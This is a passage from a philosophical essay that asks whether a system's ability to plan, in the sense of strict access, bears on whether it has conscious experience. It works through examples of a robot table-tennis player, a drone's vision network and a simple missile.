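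The word "planner" can also be misleading. *HITTER* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that kept up rallies of as many as 106 shots with human opponents. Its "planner" predicts the ball's path so that a learned controller can hit the ball. This prediction doesn't involve deciding what to do in light of several goals.

Even if the robot's planner received all the information, this would show that the robot had experience only if strict access were sufficient for experience. There is some support for that idea, since access and experience usually go together in people. But human planning evolved under tight limits on energy and from the brains our ancestors already had. Engineers can build planners in other ways, so our planning may depend on processes that produce experience while a machine's planning doesn't. In Chandaria and colleagues' terms, adding a planner improves the evidence about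 behaviour and computation but may leave the machine unchanged as a physical circuit and as an organism.

Inferring that a system has no experience because it lacks a planner assumes that strict access is necessary for experience, which the evidence from human vision can't establish. For example, a drone's recurrent vision network might build up a detailed scene of a forest that the drone uses only to avoid the trees. The drone isn't conscious of the forest by a strict access criterion, but it may well be by Lamme's theory. Its lack of a planner counts against experience only to the extent that we already favour theories that require access.

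We can be more confident that a simple missile feels nothing, but mainly for reasons other than its inability to plan. It has no needs, doesn't learn, forms no picture of its surroundings, isn't alive, and runs on a circuit that probably has very little integrated information. Theories that disagree about whether bees and language models are conscious mostly agree that the missile isn't. If an engineer changed several of these features, we should be less confident, even if the missile still couldn't plan.
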